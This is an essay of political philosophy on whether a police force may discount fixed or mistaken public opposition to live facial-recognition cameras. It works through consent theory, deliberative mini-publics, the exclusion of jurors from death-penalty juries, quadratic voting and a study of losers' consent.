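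When a refusal concerns what others may do to the person refusing, Estlund usually treats it as binding, even if it is wrong. A man who has often borrowed a friend's car and then won't lend her his own behaves badly, but she still may not take it. Similarly, someone who wrongly refuses to be touched still may not be touched. Yet a man who never lets his flatmate play the stereo eventually loses the power to forbid it. Estlund admits that he does not know why these cases differ, though he suspects that interference with a person's body or property makes a difference.

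It is hard to say which of them a face scan resembles. The police could say that a street is shared, like the flat, and that officers have always looked at faces there. An opponent could say that measuring someone's face to make a biometric template is much closer to touching them. People will probably choose the comparison that fits what they already think of the cameras, so the theory is unlikely to settle the argument.

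### Being outvoted

Locke also argued that once people have united into one community, the majority may decide for everyone, including those who said no, because a single body can only move one way. He thought that unanimity was almost impossible, since illness and business keep some people away and those who attend disagree with one another, and that a society that required it would break up almost as soon as it formed.

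This account fits a street with cameras better than the others because it doesn't require pretending that the objectors agreed. An outvoted resident has accepted, at most, a way of settling disagreements. But residents would first need to have had a vote. A survey doesn't give them one, and people who voted for the police commissioner in Avon and Somerset were choosing someone to oversee the whole force. If Parliament passes the law that the Home Office has announced, an elected majority will have decided the matter much more directly. Researchers can then test whether the losers accept the result.

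Majority rule also gives an institution no reason to leave anyone out of the count. A police force can tell a resident that she was outvoted only if it counted her vote. If it reached a majority by excluding people who would have voted no, she has no reason to regard the result as binding.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2020) argues in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* that a majority alone cannot legitimately settle questions about fundamental rights, and that citizens must be able to contest such decisions and get an answer on the substance. A court may still rule against them, but it has to give reasons, which they can use in their next challenge. Thompson's High Court case over London's policy is a challenge of this kind, which he could bring without majority support.

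### The argument for presuming agreement

Officials have a more tempting argument when an objection rests on a mistake. It goes like this:

1. The resident's objection rests on a false belief.
2. If she knew the truth, she would agree.
3. What people would agree to if they knew the truth is what should count.

The force may therefore treat her as agreeing, or at least give her objection less weight. This is somewhat decent, because most people would rather officials did not act on their mistaken views. A man who opposes a new bridge because he misread the map and thinks it will go through his garden would presumably be glad if somebody noticed the mistake.

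Showing that a belief is false is harder than it looks. The woman who thinks the police keep a record of every face is wrong about the templates but partly right about the footage, which may stay on file for up to 31 days. An official who marks her answer "mistaken" has decided that she was talking about templates. Other beliefs are predictions, and nobody can show today that a resident is wrong to expect the police to use the cameras more widely in ten years. Even when a belief is plainly false, the objection may not depend on it, since people often have several reasons.

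A force almost never knows whether a particular opponent would agree if she knew the truth. Suppose 100 opponents hold the same false belief, and a randomised experiment shows that correcting it reduces opposition among such people by 30 in every 100. If the force presumes that all 100 would agree, it is wrong about 70 of them. It could instead subtract 30 from its count of opponents without claiming to know which 30 would agree.

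That version of the argument is much better because it rests on evidence about the correction's effect. A force could usefully publish the estimate beside the actual count. It would still have to run the experiment first, since it cannot assume that information will increase support for the cameras. At the Birmingham summits, more people moved against surveillance than towards it.

### Mistaken refusals

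The claim that informed agreement is what should count conflicts with the rules of medicine. A patient's uninformed consent does not allow a surgeon to operate, but her uninformed refusal still forbids it. This is because the surgeon needs her permission to touch her, and she has not given it in either case.

The same holds outside hospitals. Estlund suggests that if someone agrees to lend you her car without realising that you have no driving licence, her consent is arguably void. But if she refuses because she wrongly thinks you have no licence, you still may not take the car, even though she would gladly lend it to you if she knew you had one. Her mistake is a good reason to show her the licence and ask again.

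A city cannot give every resident the veto a patient has over surgery, so that part of medical consent does not carry over. If one mistaken refusal could stop the cameras, one could stop almost anything, and Locke's point about Cato would apply. Refusing the cameras also affects other people, because the city may then fail to find somebody else's child, whereas a patient who turns down an operation mostly bears the consequences herself.

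The demand that a yes be informed carries over much better. A police force that cites public support as permission is using it to justify doing something to people, so it ought to show that the supporters knew what they were supporting. A mistaken no is still not a yes. The force can say that it doesn't know what the woman with the false belief thinks of the real scheme, and the honest record of her answer would be an objection with a note about the mistake.

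If nobody consulted Croydon's residents before the cameras went up, as councillors complained, it would be odd for the force to benefit by having those cameras treated as the starting point. A supporter might argue that where cameras already stand, informed consent is needed to take them down. This argument has some merit, because removing a system also affects people. But accepting it would let any institution reverse the burden of proof by acting first.

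### Misinformed supporters

Many supporters know little about the cameras either. If a false belief is a reason to discount opposition, it must also be a reason to discount support.

Suppose 60 of 100 residents support the cameras and 40 oppose them. Thirty of the supporters think the watchlist contains only people wanted for violent crimes, and would switch sides if they knew how many others are on it. Ten of the opponents think the police keep a record of every face, and would switch sides if they knew about the deletion.

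| How the force treats mistaken answers | Support | Oppose | Share in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every answer as given | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Presumes that mistaken opponents agree | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Presumes that mistaken people on both sides would switch | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Leaves out mistaken people on both sides | 30 | 30 | 50% |

All four results come from the same 100 answers. A force that corrects only its opponents' mistakes reports 70 per cent support for a scheme that only 40 per cent would want if everyone knew the facts. It can do this without being dishonest, because officials who spend their days answering critics hear the critics' errors constantly and have far fewer chances to learn what their supporters have misunderstood.

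The force is seeking residents' approval while also judging which of them are informed. If it writes a short quiz, its choice of questions largely determines whose answers it can doubt, since mostly opponents will get a question about deleted templates wrong, while mostly supporters will get one about the size of the watchlist wrong. A surgeon who recommends an operation has a similar conflict of interest, but the patient can get a second opinion and can refuse even for reasons the surgeon thinks are bad. An independent body could write the quiz with questions from both camps and fix the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Somebody would still have to decide how much residents need to know about cameras before their opinions count in full, and no other local decision requires them to pass a test.

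### Deferring to a mini-public

A force could inform some residents and ask what they think, rather than guess what informed residents would think. Lafont (2017) explains that some supporters of mini-publics want officials to adopt the mini-publics' recommendations without asking other citizens to ratify them. These supporters expect better decisions as a result, because the recommendations reflect public opinion after people have thought about the subject.

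Lafont thinks this asks everyone else for *blind deference*. In her sense, a person defers blindly if she has no reason to expect the people deciding for her to reach the decision she would have reached if she had thought about it with the relevant information. She may know nothing about the subject and still not defer blindly. For example, a resident who follows a civil liberties group's advice on a technical question because she shares its values has a reason to expect that it will decide as she would.

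She has no such reason to follow the majority of a mini-public. If it resembles the population, only some of its members share her values. If it votes for cameras by 30 to 20, the people most like her may have been among the 20. The members' hard work and good briefing make it more likely that they chose well, but she can't infer from this that they chose by her standards.

Deferring to a mini-public can also make it much harder to campaign against its proposal. Lafont imagines a referendum in which voters with no view of their own follow a mini-public, so that its proposal wins 80 per cent of the vote instead of 65. The result then looks like overwhelming agreement. A police force that announced "residents have considered this and approve" could create the same impression after consulting a group of 50.

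People who know only what a majority decided also can't tell what else they would have to accept. Lafont makes this point about gene editing, and it applies equally to cameras. If the members approved the cameras because they thought scans were harmless, there is little reason to keep them away from protests, but there is good reason if the members thought scans were harmful but worth it to catch murderers. A resident cannot make the decision her own until she knows which reason the members had and whether she believes it.

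Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, replied that officials have to listen to some version of the public. Without the views of people who have thought about the subject, they will rely on ordinary polls, in which most respondents haven't. He gave the example of Japan in 2011, when the government was considering privatising pensions. In a deliberative poll, support for the idea fell from 69 to 29 per cent once participants had considered the risk of investing for their own retirement. Both figures come from a sample that left out nearly everyone in Japan, so the complaint about being left out applies to both. Fishkin compares the choice to one between a jury's verdicts before and after a trial, where nobody would want the first.

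He also denies that outsiders must follow blindly, because organisers can publish the reasons why people changed their minds. A Japanese worker who never attended could still see that the members were worried about risk, and could ask herself whether she was too. Fishkin regards a deliberative poll as second best to a national "Deliberation Day", on which almost everyone would discuss the issues in small groups.

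Fishkin seems right about which poll officials should learn from, and Lafont seems right that neither poll gives them the consent of people who didn't take part. Their positions are closer than the dispute suggests. Lafont supports using mini-publics to give citizens better information and arguments, and she accepts that some could have limited decision-making power, provided they don't bypass everyone else. If residents can read and challenge a mini-public's reasons before the decision, a force can use the result without asking anyone to defer blindly.

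Ordinary people may be more willing to defer than Lafont thinks they should be. In 2022 researchers surveyed about 1,000 Americans, recruited online and not nationally representative, on moral questions such as abortion and eating meat. Most said they would not change their minds even if an important fact turned out differently. For example, most of those who did not consider early abortion immoral said strong evidence that the fetus was conscious would not change their view.

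The researchers then described methods of settling such disagreements, including democracy, a debate between well-intentioned experts, and thinking about the issue for a very long time. They asked whether these methods lead to good social policy, and then whether they would in an imaginary future society whose members are much cleverer than anyone alive, well educated and determined to find the best solution. On average, people agreed that the methods would. People still leaned towards agreeing when a method led to the opposite of their own view on abortion, except when the method was asking friends and family.

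So a person may be unwilling to change their mind on a question and still accept that other people could settle it well. Fixed opponents of police cameras, then, may not reject every decision in favour of them. But people tend to agree with statements in surveys, and most of these respondents expected the processes to end up closer to their own views, which makes it easy to defer. They also called the outcome good policy, which isn't quite the same as agreeing to live under it. And they approved of an ideal process, which no real mini-public is.

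### Answered and answerable

The argument for presuming agreement depends on treating an *answerable* objection as if it had been *answered*. An objection is answerable if some reply would satisfy the person who made it. It has been answered only when the institution has given her that reply and she has had a chance to respond. The woman who thinks the police keep a record of every face may have an answerable objection for years without anyone replying to it.

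If her objection is so easy to answer, the force should answer it. If she then drops it, the force has no objection left to discount, and if she keeps it, the force was wrong to think she would agree once she knew the truth. Presuming her agreement saves the force only the cost of a letter. The presumption could be of some use when officials cannot reach people in time, perhaps in an emergency, but police forces plan camera deployments weeks ahead and hold meetings about them.

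The reply might also change the force's mind. Lafont imagines a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. She is sure that he is wrong, but she still owes him reasons that address what he actually thinks, so that he can come to accept the rule for himself. In Lafont's second example, a mother forbids a vegan diet with just as much confidence, but if she takes her son's arguments seriously, she may find that he is right. An official who corrects the woman's belief about stored faces will have to mention that footage is kept for 31 days, and may then wonder whether the police need to keep it that long.

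Answering an objection doesn't require persuading the person who raised it. A police force can explain to a lawyer why it thinks scanning people without suspicion is justified, listen to his reply, and go ahead although he still disagrees. It has answered him in Lafont's sense, because it has dealt with his argument rather than ignored it, but it should still count him as an opponent.

Words alone can't answer a conditional objection. The resident who wants a strong regulator will have her objection answered only when one exists. A force that counts her as a supporter before then is counting her support for a scheme it doesn't yet run.

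## Whether fixed opposition may be discounted

Suppose the police have explained to the lawyer why they think scanning people without suspicion is justified, and he still objects. Officials might reasonably wonder what more they owe him. There are three decent arguments for giving his objection less weight from then on, and none of them depends on his being foolish.

### The arguments for discounting

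The simplest argument is about effort:

1. An institution consults people to find changes that would make its plan acceptable to more of them.
2. No change would make the plan acceptable to a fixed opponent.
3. An hour spent on him is an hour not spent on somebody who could be satisfied.

Officials should concentrate on people whose opposition is not fixed. A police force with one community officer and a hundred angry letters has to choose whom to answer first, and it seems perverse to begin with the people it cannot help.

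Another argument is about power:

1. A fixed opponent will never agree.
2. If the force may act only with his agreement, it may never act.
3. Other people then bear the cost, perhaps including the family of a missing child whom the cameras would have found.

A small group could decide for everybody simply by refusing to move, and people would learn that it pays to be stubborn.

The most philosophical argument comes from deliberative democrats, who think political decisions are legitimate when they result from public reasoning among the people affected:

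1. People who want to settle a question for everyone owe the others reasons that those others could accept, and a fair hearing in return.
2. Somebody whose view no evidence could change is not giving them that hearing.
3. If he won't let the others influence him, they need not let him influence them.

Psychologists offer some support for the claim about evidence. *The Problem with Morality* (Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) reviews research on moral convictions and argues that people often reject or reinterpret facts that conflict with those convictions. It also describes an experiment about an imaginary man, Robert, who had to choose between spending $100,000 to save one child's life and spending it on hospital improvements. Robert chose the child, but participants still wanted to punish him for considering the alternative. If some residents feel this way about face scanning, a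 police force could anger them just by asking how many arrests would make it worthwhile.

### Where the arguments fall short

The argument about effort rests on too narrow an idea of consultation. A force also consults to learn whether its plan is any good, and the people who will never accept the plan have often studied it most closely. Liberty, for example, pointed out how little London's watchlists vary from one area to another, which ought to interest supporters of the cameras too. Officials also can't know that someone is a fixed opponent until they have engaged with him, because the survey questions meant to identify such people are unreliable. The argument does justify the more modest conclusion that a force that has answered the lawyer properly need not repeat its answer at a fifth meeting.

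The argument about power shows only that one person's refusal should not be decisive, which nobody who counts votes disputes. It does not show that a person whose opposition is fixed should count for less than one vote. If 80 residents want the cameras and 20 never will, the 20 lose, and they would lose by the same margin if a judge's approval could have won over every one of them.

The argument from public reasoning wrongly assumes that people who are indifferent to consequences are also indifferent to reasons. The lawyer won't give up his right in exchange for a number of arrests, but he may still listen to an argument about whether he has that right. Even people who listen to nobody keep a full vote in elections. Officials count a ballot even if the voter chose the candidate for his looks, because a government that could grade its voters' reasoning would be more dangerous than the bad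 reasoning. The duty to offer reasons is a good standard for argument, but it doesn't follow that people who fail to meet it should lose part of their say.

### Rights that do not yield to benefits

A person who claims a right should be hard to persuade with figures about benefits. If the police could beat a suspect whenever a beating would solve enough crimes, suspects would have no right against beatings. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called rights "trumps" for this reason. Someone who thinks police beatings should be illegal however great the benefits would count as consequence-insensitive on the psychologists' question, but nobody would suggest excluding her from a consultation on interrogation.

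European human rights law treats scanning a face very differently from beating someone. It allows no exceptions to the ban on torture, but it lets a state interfere with privacy if the interference is lawful and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The lawyer is therefore claiming a stronger right to walk down the street unidentified than the law gives him, and he may be wrong. But officials can find that out only by examining his argument, because whether arrest figures change his mind has no bearing on whether the argument is good. If they examine it and reject it, they have treated it as they would treat anyone's. They would be discounting it if they gave it less weight because he wouldn't change his mind.

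### Laundering preferences

Some philosophers have looked for principled reasons to set certain preferences aside. Robert Goodin, a political theorist, asked what a government that tries to satisfy people's preferences should do about nasty ones, such as a sadist's wish to see others suffer. It could let every preference into the calculation and then forbid certain results, usually by giving people rights. Goodin called this an *output filter*. He preferred *input filters*, which keep some preferences out of the calculation, and called this process *laundering*.

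Goodin wanted the grounds for laundering a person's preferences to come from that person's own preferences where possible. A smoker may buy cigarettes every day, but her repeated attempts to quit are better evidence of what she wants. He also thought people judge their own interests badly in some well-defined circumstances. They adapt their wishes to what they can get, tell themselves that an unlikely misfortune "will never happen to me", and neglect the distant future. He argued that officials with no personal stake can do better in those cases, partly because they work with statistics.

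Very little of this applies to the lawyer, whose objection doesn't depend on a probability or conflict with anything else he wants. It applies better to some supporters. A woman may favour the cameras because she assumes the software will never mistake her for a thief, or because she has been filmed so often that she no longer minds. A police force that wants the cameras has a stake, so it does not meet Goodin's condition for judging other people's interests on their behalf.

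Dworkin instead distinguished *personal* preferences, which are about what the person herself will have or do, from *external* preferences, which are about what other people should have or do. He thought counting external preferences gives some people's interests more than their share of weight. If non-swimmers vote for a public pool because they admire swimmers, the swimmers' interests count more than once. If white voters oppose a benefit out of contempt for the Black people who would receive it, those people's interests count for less.

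| A resident's view | On Dworkin's distinction | On Goodin's approach |
|---|---|---|
| The police should not scan me | Personal, so it counts | Counts, unless she has misjudged a risk |
| The police should not scan anyone they do not suspect | Partly external, if officials treat it as a preference | Counts, since nothing else she wants conflicts with it |
| The cameras are fine, because a false match will never happen to me | Personal, so it counts | Doubtful, because people misjudge such risks |
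| The police should scan the people on that estate, who deserve it | External, so it should not count | A candidate for laundering, because it is spiteful |

Dworkin's theory does not justify discounting the typical principled objection, though the second row may seem to an official to do so. Dworkin thought nobody could reliably separate personal from external preferences. He therefore did not ask officials to strike out votes, but wanted rights that would block decisions which external preferences had probably produced. Those rights protect the people under the cameras, so using the theory to silence an objector reverses its purpose.

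Excluding external objections would also exclude that of a white woman who opposes the cameras because she fears officers will use them to stop young Black men. The young men would have to object for themselves, and there are fewer of them. In any case, "the police have no right to do this" is a judgement that can be correct or mistaken, more like a juror's opinion about guilt than a taste for swimming pools. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, likewise separates political and moral preferences from external ones.

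### Supporters and institutions that have already decided

Any rule for discounting fixed opponents must also cover fixed supporters, who can act on conscience just as opponents can. *Conscience Is Not One-Sided*, an academic's contribution to the debate about AI, objects to the assumption that conscience belongs mainly to the critics, and points out that the printing press spread propaganda and served commerce but also democratised literacy. A woman whose sister was murdered may think it shameful not to use every lawful means of finding killers. Disappointing arrest figures would not change her mind, just as good ones would not change the lawyer's.

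The institution's position can also be fixed. A force that would deploy its vans whatever residents told it is as inflexible as the lawyer, so it has little basis for complaining that he won't listen. Its inflexibility also matters more than his because it controls the vans.

In *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa* (2014), a Portuguese translation of a 2001 essay, the political theorist Iris Marion Young constructs an argument between a deliberative democrat and an activist. The deliberative democrat thinks people in conflict should sit down together and reason towards an agreement that all can accept. The activist normally refuses. He says that powerful officials have no motive to sit down with him, and that if they did, they could steer the discussion unfairly. He also says his presence would lend legitimacy to institutions he considers unjust. He prefers pickets, boycotts and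 noisy demonstrations.

The deliberative democrat calls this unreasonable. Young replies on the activist's behalf that a reasonable person understands a range of alternatives, chooses among them after reflection, and is willing to justify the choice to others. The activist does all of this. He explains himself to his comrades, to passers-by and to television reporters, and declines only in a room his opponents control. Young adds that officials often use the word "extremist" to dismiss any claim that questions something basic about existing institutions.

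She did not think the activist wins the argument. Drake (2007), in *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*, quotes her as saying that the best response is to "affirm them both while recognizing the tension between them". Talisse (2005), in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, defended deliberative democracy against her activist and challenged him in return. One difficulty is that a man who talks only to allies and reporters has few chances to discover that he is wrong. Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before The Revolution*, noted that the obligation to persuade rather than pressure applies only in highly favourable conditions, and asked how people should behave without them. His answer was roughly that activists should assume good faith until they have evidence against it, try persuasion first, and keep any pressure proportionate.

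If a police force consults only on how the cameras should operate, an opponent who stays away has not shown that his mind is closed. Following Fung's answer, the force could publish in advance what result would make it drop the plan. An opponent who still refused to attend would have a weaker excuse, though he might doubt the promise.

### The dispute over moralised opposition to AI

The psychologists who found that most opponents of AI are consequence-insensitive disagree about how to regard them. In March 2026, Michael Inzlicht wrote that people who offer one practical reason after another for refusing AI are "rationalizing their gut intuitions". He has since argued that people should moralise as little as possible, and that when they do, their judgements should respond to evidence. He gave the example of countries where most people regard homosexuality as an abomination. If they hold this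 as an absolute rule, no fact about gay people's lives can refute it.

Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, was more concerned with keeping such critics in the discussion. When readers asked whether she wanted people to stop moralising AI, she said she wanted the moralisers to engage fully. AI companies have money and lobbyists while their critics have little power, and inaccurate criticism is easy to dismiss. One reader objected that getting companies to put responsibility ahead of profit might be harder than getting critics to keep taking part. Another suggested that people moralise because the companies never offered them a discussion worth joining, which is close to what Young's activist would say.

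In her August essay, Oldemburgo de Mello considers whether absolute moral opposition to AI is reasonable. Inzlicht writes in his introduction that she accepts it could be, then asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and about how people come to moralise things. He adds that she does not spare him.

Inzlicht is right that firmness protects cruel rules as well as just ones, so firmness is no evidence either way. An abolitionist in 1800 was right to oppose slavery regardless of what would happen to the price of sugar. It also settles little if opponents' feelings came before their arguments, since supporters of AI presumably have feelings too. Kovacheff and colleagues describe moral opposition as an impediment to progress, which assumes that the disputed technology is progress, though they also say that scientists distort evidence when it touches their own values. In practice, the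 researchers' findings support engagement. The four-study version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that reaping AI's benefits may require addressing moral concerns instead of relying only on pragmatic arguments.

### Excluding opponents from juries

American courts have removed fixed opponents from juries for decades. In a death penalty case, the same jury usually decides whether the defendant is guilty and then whether to sentence him to death. Judges exclude people whose opposition to the penalty would stop them from considering it, a practice called *death qualification*.

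*Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968) concerned a state law that let prosecutors remove any prospective juror with "conscientious scruples" against the death penalty. At William Witherspoon's trial, they removed 47 people, nearly half of those called, although only five said that they would never vote for death. The Supreme Court overturned the death sentence and said that a jury made up only of people who believe in the penalty "cannot speak for the community". But it allowed states to keep removing people who make it unmistakably clear that they would vote against death whatever the evidence. The court let the conviction stand because it found too little evidence that such juries are more likely to convict.

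Claudia Cowan, William Thompson and Phoebe Ellsworth published better evidence in 1984. They showed 288 adults a two-and-a-half-hour film of a murder trial. Before any discussion, 77.9 per cent of the 258 who could have served in a death penalty case voted to convict, compared with 53.3 per cent of the 30 whom a judge would have excluded. The participants then deliberated in juries of 12. Members of juries with two to four excludable people were more critical of the witnesses and remembered the evidence better than members of juries with none.

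The 53.3 per cent figure comes from only 30 excludable people, so its margin of error is about 18 points. The participants were also not deciding a real case. Still, the gap is large, and other studies of the period found differences in the same direction.

In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that death qualification makes juries somewhat more likely to convict, as the studies had found, but allowed the practice anyway. The majority reasoned that the excluded people are not a distinctive group like women or a racial minority, because what they share is an attitude that would prevent them from doing part of a juror's job. Six years later, in *Morgan v. Illinois*, the court applied the rule in the other direction, holding that defendants may have any juror removed who would always vote for death after a conviction.

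An attitude can still be spread unevenly. In a California survey that Ellsworth published with Robert Fitzgerald in 1984, about 17 per cent of people who could judge guilt fairly would never have voted for the death penalty. The figure was about a quarter among Black respondents and a sixth among white ones. If 17 per cent of potential jurors are excludable and jurors vote as they did in the filmed trial, removing the excludable ones raises the expected share of guilty votes only from about 74 to 78 per cent. But a randomly chosen jury of 12 would include at least one excludable juror about nine times in ten, and where a verdict must be unanimous, that one juror could block it.

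Jury selection in death penalty cases is a weak precedent for screening a police force's panel on facial recognition. A legislature has already authorised the death penalty, so a juror who will never impose it is refusing a task that the law assigns to her. If a panel is asked whether the police should use the cameras, "never" is one of the possible answers, and a member who gives it is doing what the panel was asked to do.

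Screening would make more sense for a panel that advises on, say, the size of watchlists after Parliament has approved the cameras. Even then, the organisers should ask whether a person can do the task, not whether she opposes the cameras, since many opponents could compare two watchlists well. The organisers would also have to remove anyone who would approve every watchlist, and say publicly that the panel was never asked whether the cameras should exist. The mock juries suggest that removing a handful of opponents from a panel of 50 would hardly change the vote, but might also remove the people most inclined to question the briefing.

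### A verdict on each form of discounting

An institution may not refuse to engage with an objection because the person who holds it is unlikely to change their mind. It owes every serious argument one proper answer, and another if the argument or the scheme changes. A police force that extends its cameras from vans to lamp posts has to go back to the lawyer, because his objection to permanent scanning may be stronger than his objection to an occasional van. Once an institution has given these answers, it may spend its remaining time on people it could satisfy. Fixed opponents may then get fewer meetings, but they keep their full say in the decision.

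Leaving fixed opponents out of the count is the least defensible form of discounting, because it changes the reported level of support without changing anyone's mind, and readers of the headline can't tell. A force may publish a breakdown showing how many opponents would accept the cameras with a judge's approval and how many would reject them under any conditions, as long as all of them stay in the total. It may also ask which safeguards people would want if the cameras went ahead. It should ask fixed opponents too, since a person who rejects every version of a scheme can still think one version much worse than another.

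It is sometimes right to give an objection less weight, but never because it is fixed. Officials may give little weight to a false claim, or to a supposed right that they have examined and rejected. Those grounds apply equally to objectors who are willing to change their minds. Officials may also favour a safeguard that satisfies 30 people over one that satisfies nobody. This gives fixed opponents less influence over the choice of safeguard, because they have less to gain from it, but their views still count fully in deciding whether to have the cameras at all.

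### Whether intensity should add weight

If fixed opponents should not count for less, perhaps people who feel very strongly should count for more. The political scientist Robert Dahl considered this problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). Suppose a majority mildly prefers one policy and a minority passionately prefers another. It seems wrong for the majority to win automatically. But Dahl saw no way to observe and compare how strongly people feel, since only their behavior can be observed. He also doubted that constitutional rules could solve the problem. The US Senate, for example, gives extra weight to people in small states however strongly they feel.

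Economists have since proposed *quadratic voting*, in which everyone receives the same number of credits to spread over several decisions, and casting *n* votes on one decision costs *n*² credits. Suppose 100 residents have 25 credits each. Twenty opponents of the cameras spend all their credits on this decision and cast five votes each, for a total of 100. Sixty mild supporters spend one credit each and cast 60 votes, and the other 20 residents save their credits for the library, so the cameras are rejected. If the supporters had cared enough to spend four credits each, they would have cast two votes each and won with 120.

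People who exaggerate how strongly they feel about one issue have fewer credits left for others, whereas writing an angry letter involves no such trade-off. But the method gives more weight to strong feeling whatever its source, so a group that badly wants the police to harass its neighbours would also gain from it. It also wouldn't help fixed opponents as such, because the calm ones might use their credits on another issue, such as the library.

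It seems better to treat intensity as a reason to investigate. If people in one district object much more fiercely than people elsewhere, officers may be stopping them more often. Those extra stops would be a reason to limit the cameras there, whether the residents are furious or merely tired. Giving extra votes to furious residents would overlook those who are stopped just as often but are too tired to object as fiercely.

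### Losing and accepting the result

People whose views are fully counted can still lose, and a decision works much better if the losers accept it as binding. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a way to encourage this *losers' consent*. They recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research, and had them vote on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. However a participant voted, an on-screen message said that the decision had gone the other way.

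Of the 181 participants, 86 explored a display of other people's views before they saw the result. The display placed each person along a line by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. These participants had to open at least three profiles, covering low, medium and high support, and could listen to recordings of those people describing their experiences. The other 95 saw only the proposal and the result. Separately, 90 of the 181 had talked to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions in an earlier session.

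Among people who had not been interviewed, the display had these effects:

| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision was reached | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Support for the policies | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

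The display increased people's trust in the decision but had no clear effect on what they thought of the policy. This is encouraging for institutions facing fixed opponents, because it suggests that an institution can gain some acceptance without changing minds about the policy. The effect on willingness to abide by the decision, the measure closest to losers' consent, was about half as large as the effect on trust and fell just short of statistical significance.

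The display had much less effect on trust among people who had given an interview, only about 0.18 (0.71 minus 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If so, campaigners who have put years into opposing police cameras may be the hardest to reconcile. But the interviewed participants came from an earlier round of recruitment, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

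Nobody in the experiment had to live with a decision, and the comparison group had seen almost nothing, so a simple explanation of the result might have worked as well as the recordings. The study also did not identify fixed opponents. Opponents who object on moral grounds may care less about procedure. Kovacheff and colleagues cite research in which people who were sure of a defendant's guilt before the trial thought it morally necessary to punish him and gave little weight to due process.

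More troubling, the researchers rigged the crowd by selecting profiles whose average support matched the announced result and leaned against each participant's own view. Participants therefore came to trust a decision that their votes could not have affected. Some of them suspected, with some reason, that the percentages were not real. The method was sensible for an experiment, but it shows that a force could raise trust with a misleading display as well as an honest one, so higher trust does not prove that the losers had a fair chance.

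### What outvoted residents are owed

The researchers also interviewed 22 participants, and several were dissatisfied with being told only that a majority had decided. "That's not a reason," one said. People asked for tallies, an explanation of why a proposal had passed or failed, and a chance to vote again. A police force owes outvoted residents the same things, fixed opponents as much as anyone, because they will live under a decision they reject.

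In its explanation, the force should address the strongest objection and admit what it could not answer. If it says only that most residents support the cameras, the lawyer learns just that he lost. He is entitled to know why the force thinks it may check people it does not suspect.

Live cameras don't allow individual opt-outs, but a police force can come closer to offering one than it does with a sign at the edge of the zone. It could keep one route to the station free of cameras, or announce the days on which the van will be out. It would lose some arrests, since wanted people could avoid the cameras too. Where avoiding the cameras would make someone lose her job or miss a doctor's appointment, the force should have to show that the lost arrests matter more.

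Limits can reduce the burden on the losing side even when they persuade no one. Keeping the cameras away from protests protects the lawyer's ability to campaign against the cameras, though it won't satisfy him. That protection deserves priority over most others, because outvoted people have good reason to accept a result only if they can try to reverse it.

For the same reason, permission for the cameras should expire after a fixed term, such as two years, unless the council or Parliament renews it. The force would then have to make its case again, and opponents wouldn't have to campaign to reopen a settled matter. The force should say at the start what will be measured, including wrongful stops as well as arrests, and someone else should measure it. If the force runs the review itself and the review cannot end the scheme, Young's activist has another good reason not to take part.

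Residents also need a way to appeal. A person stopped after a false match should be able to get an explanation, a corrected record and, if the stop did harm, compensation, without having to bring a High Court case as Shaun Thompson did. People who object to the whole scheme need a body that can hear their complaint and suspend the cameras if it agrees. One participant in the experiment said she would have to honour a decision she disliked, but could still protest and write letters. A police force that wants her acceptance should read those letters and should not report her acceptance as support.
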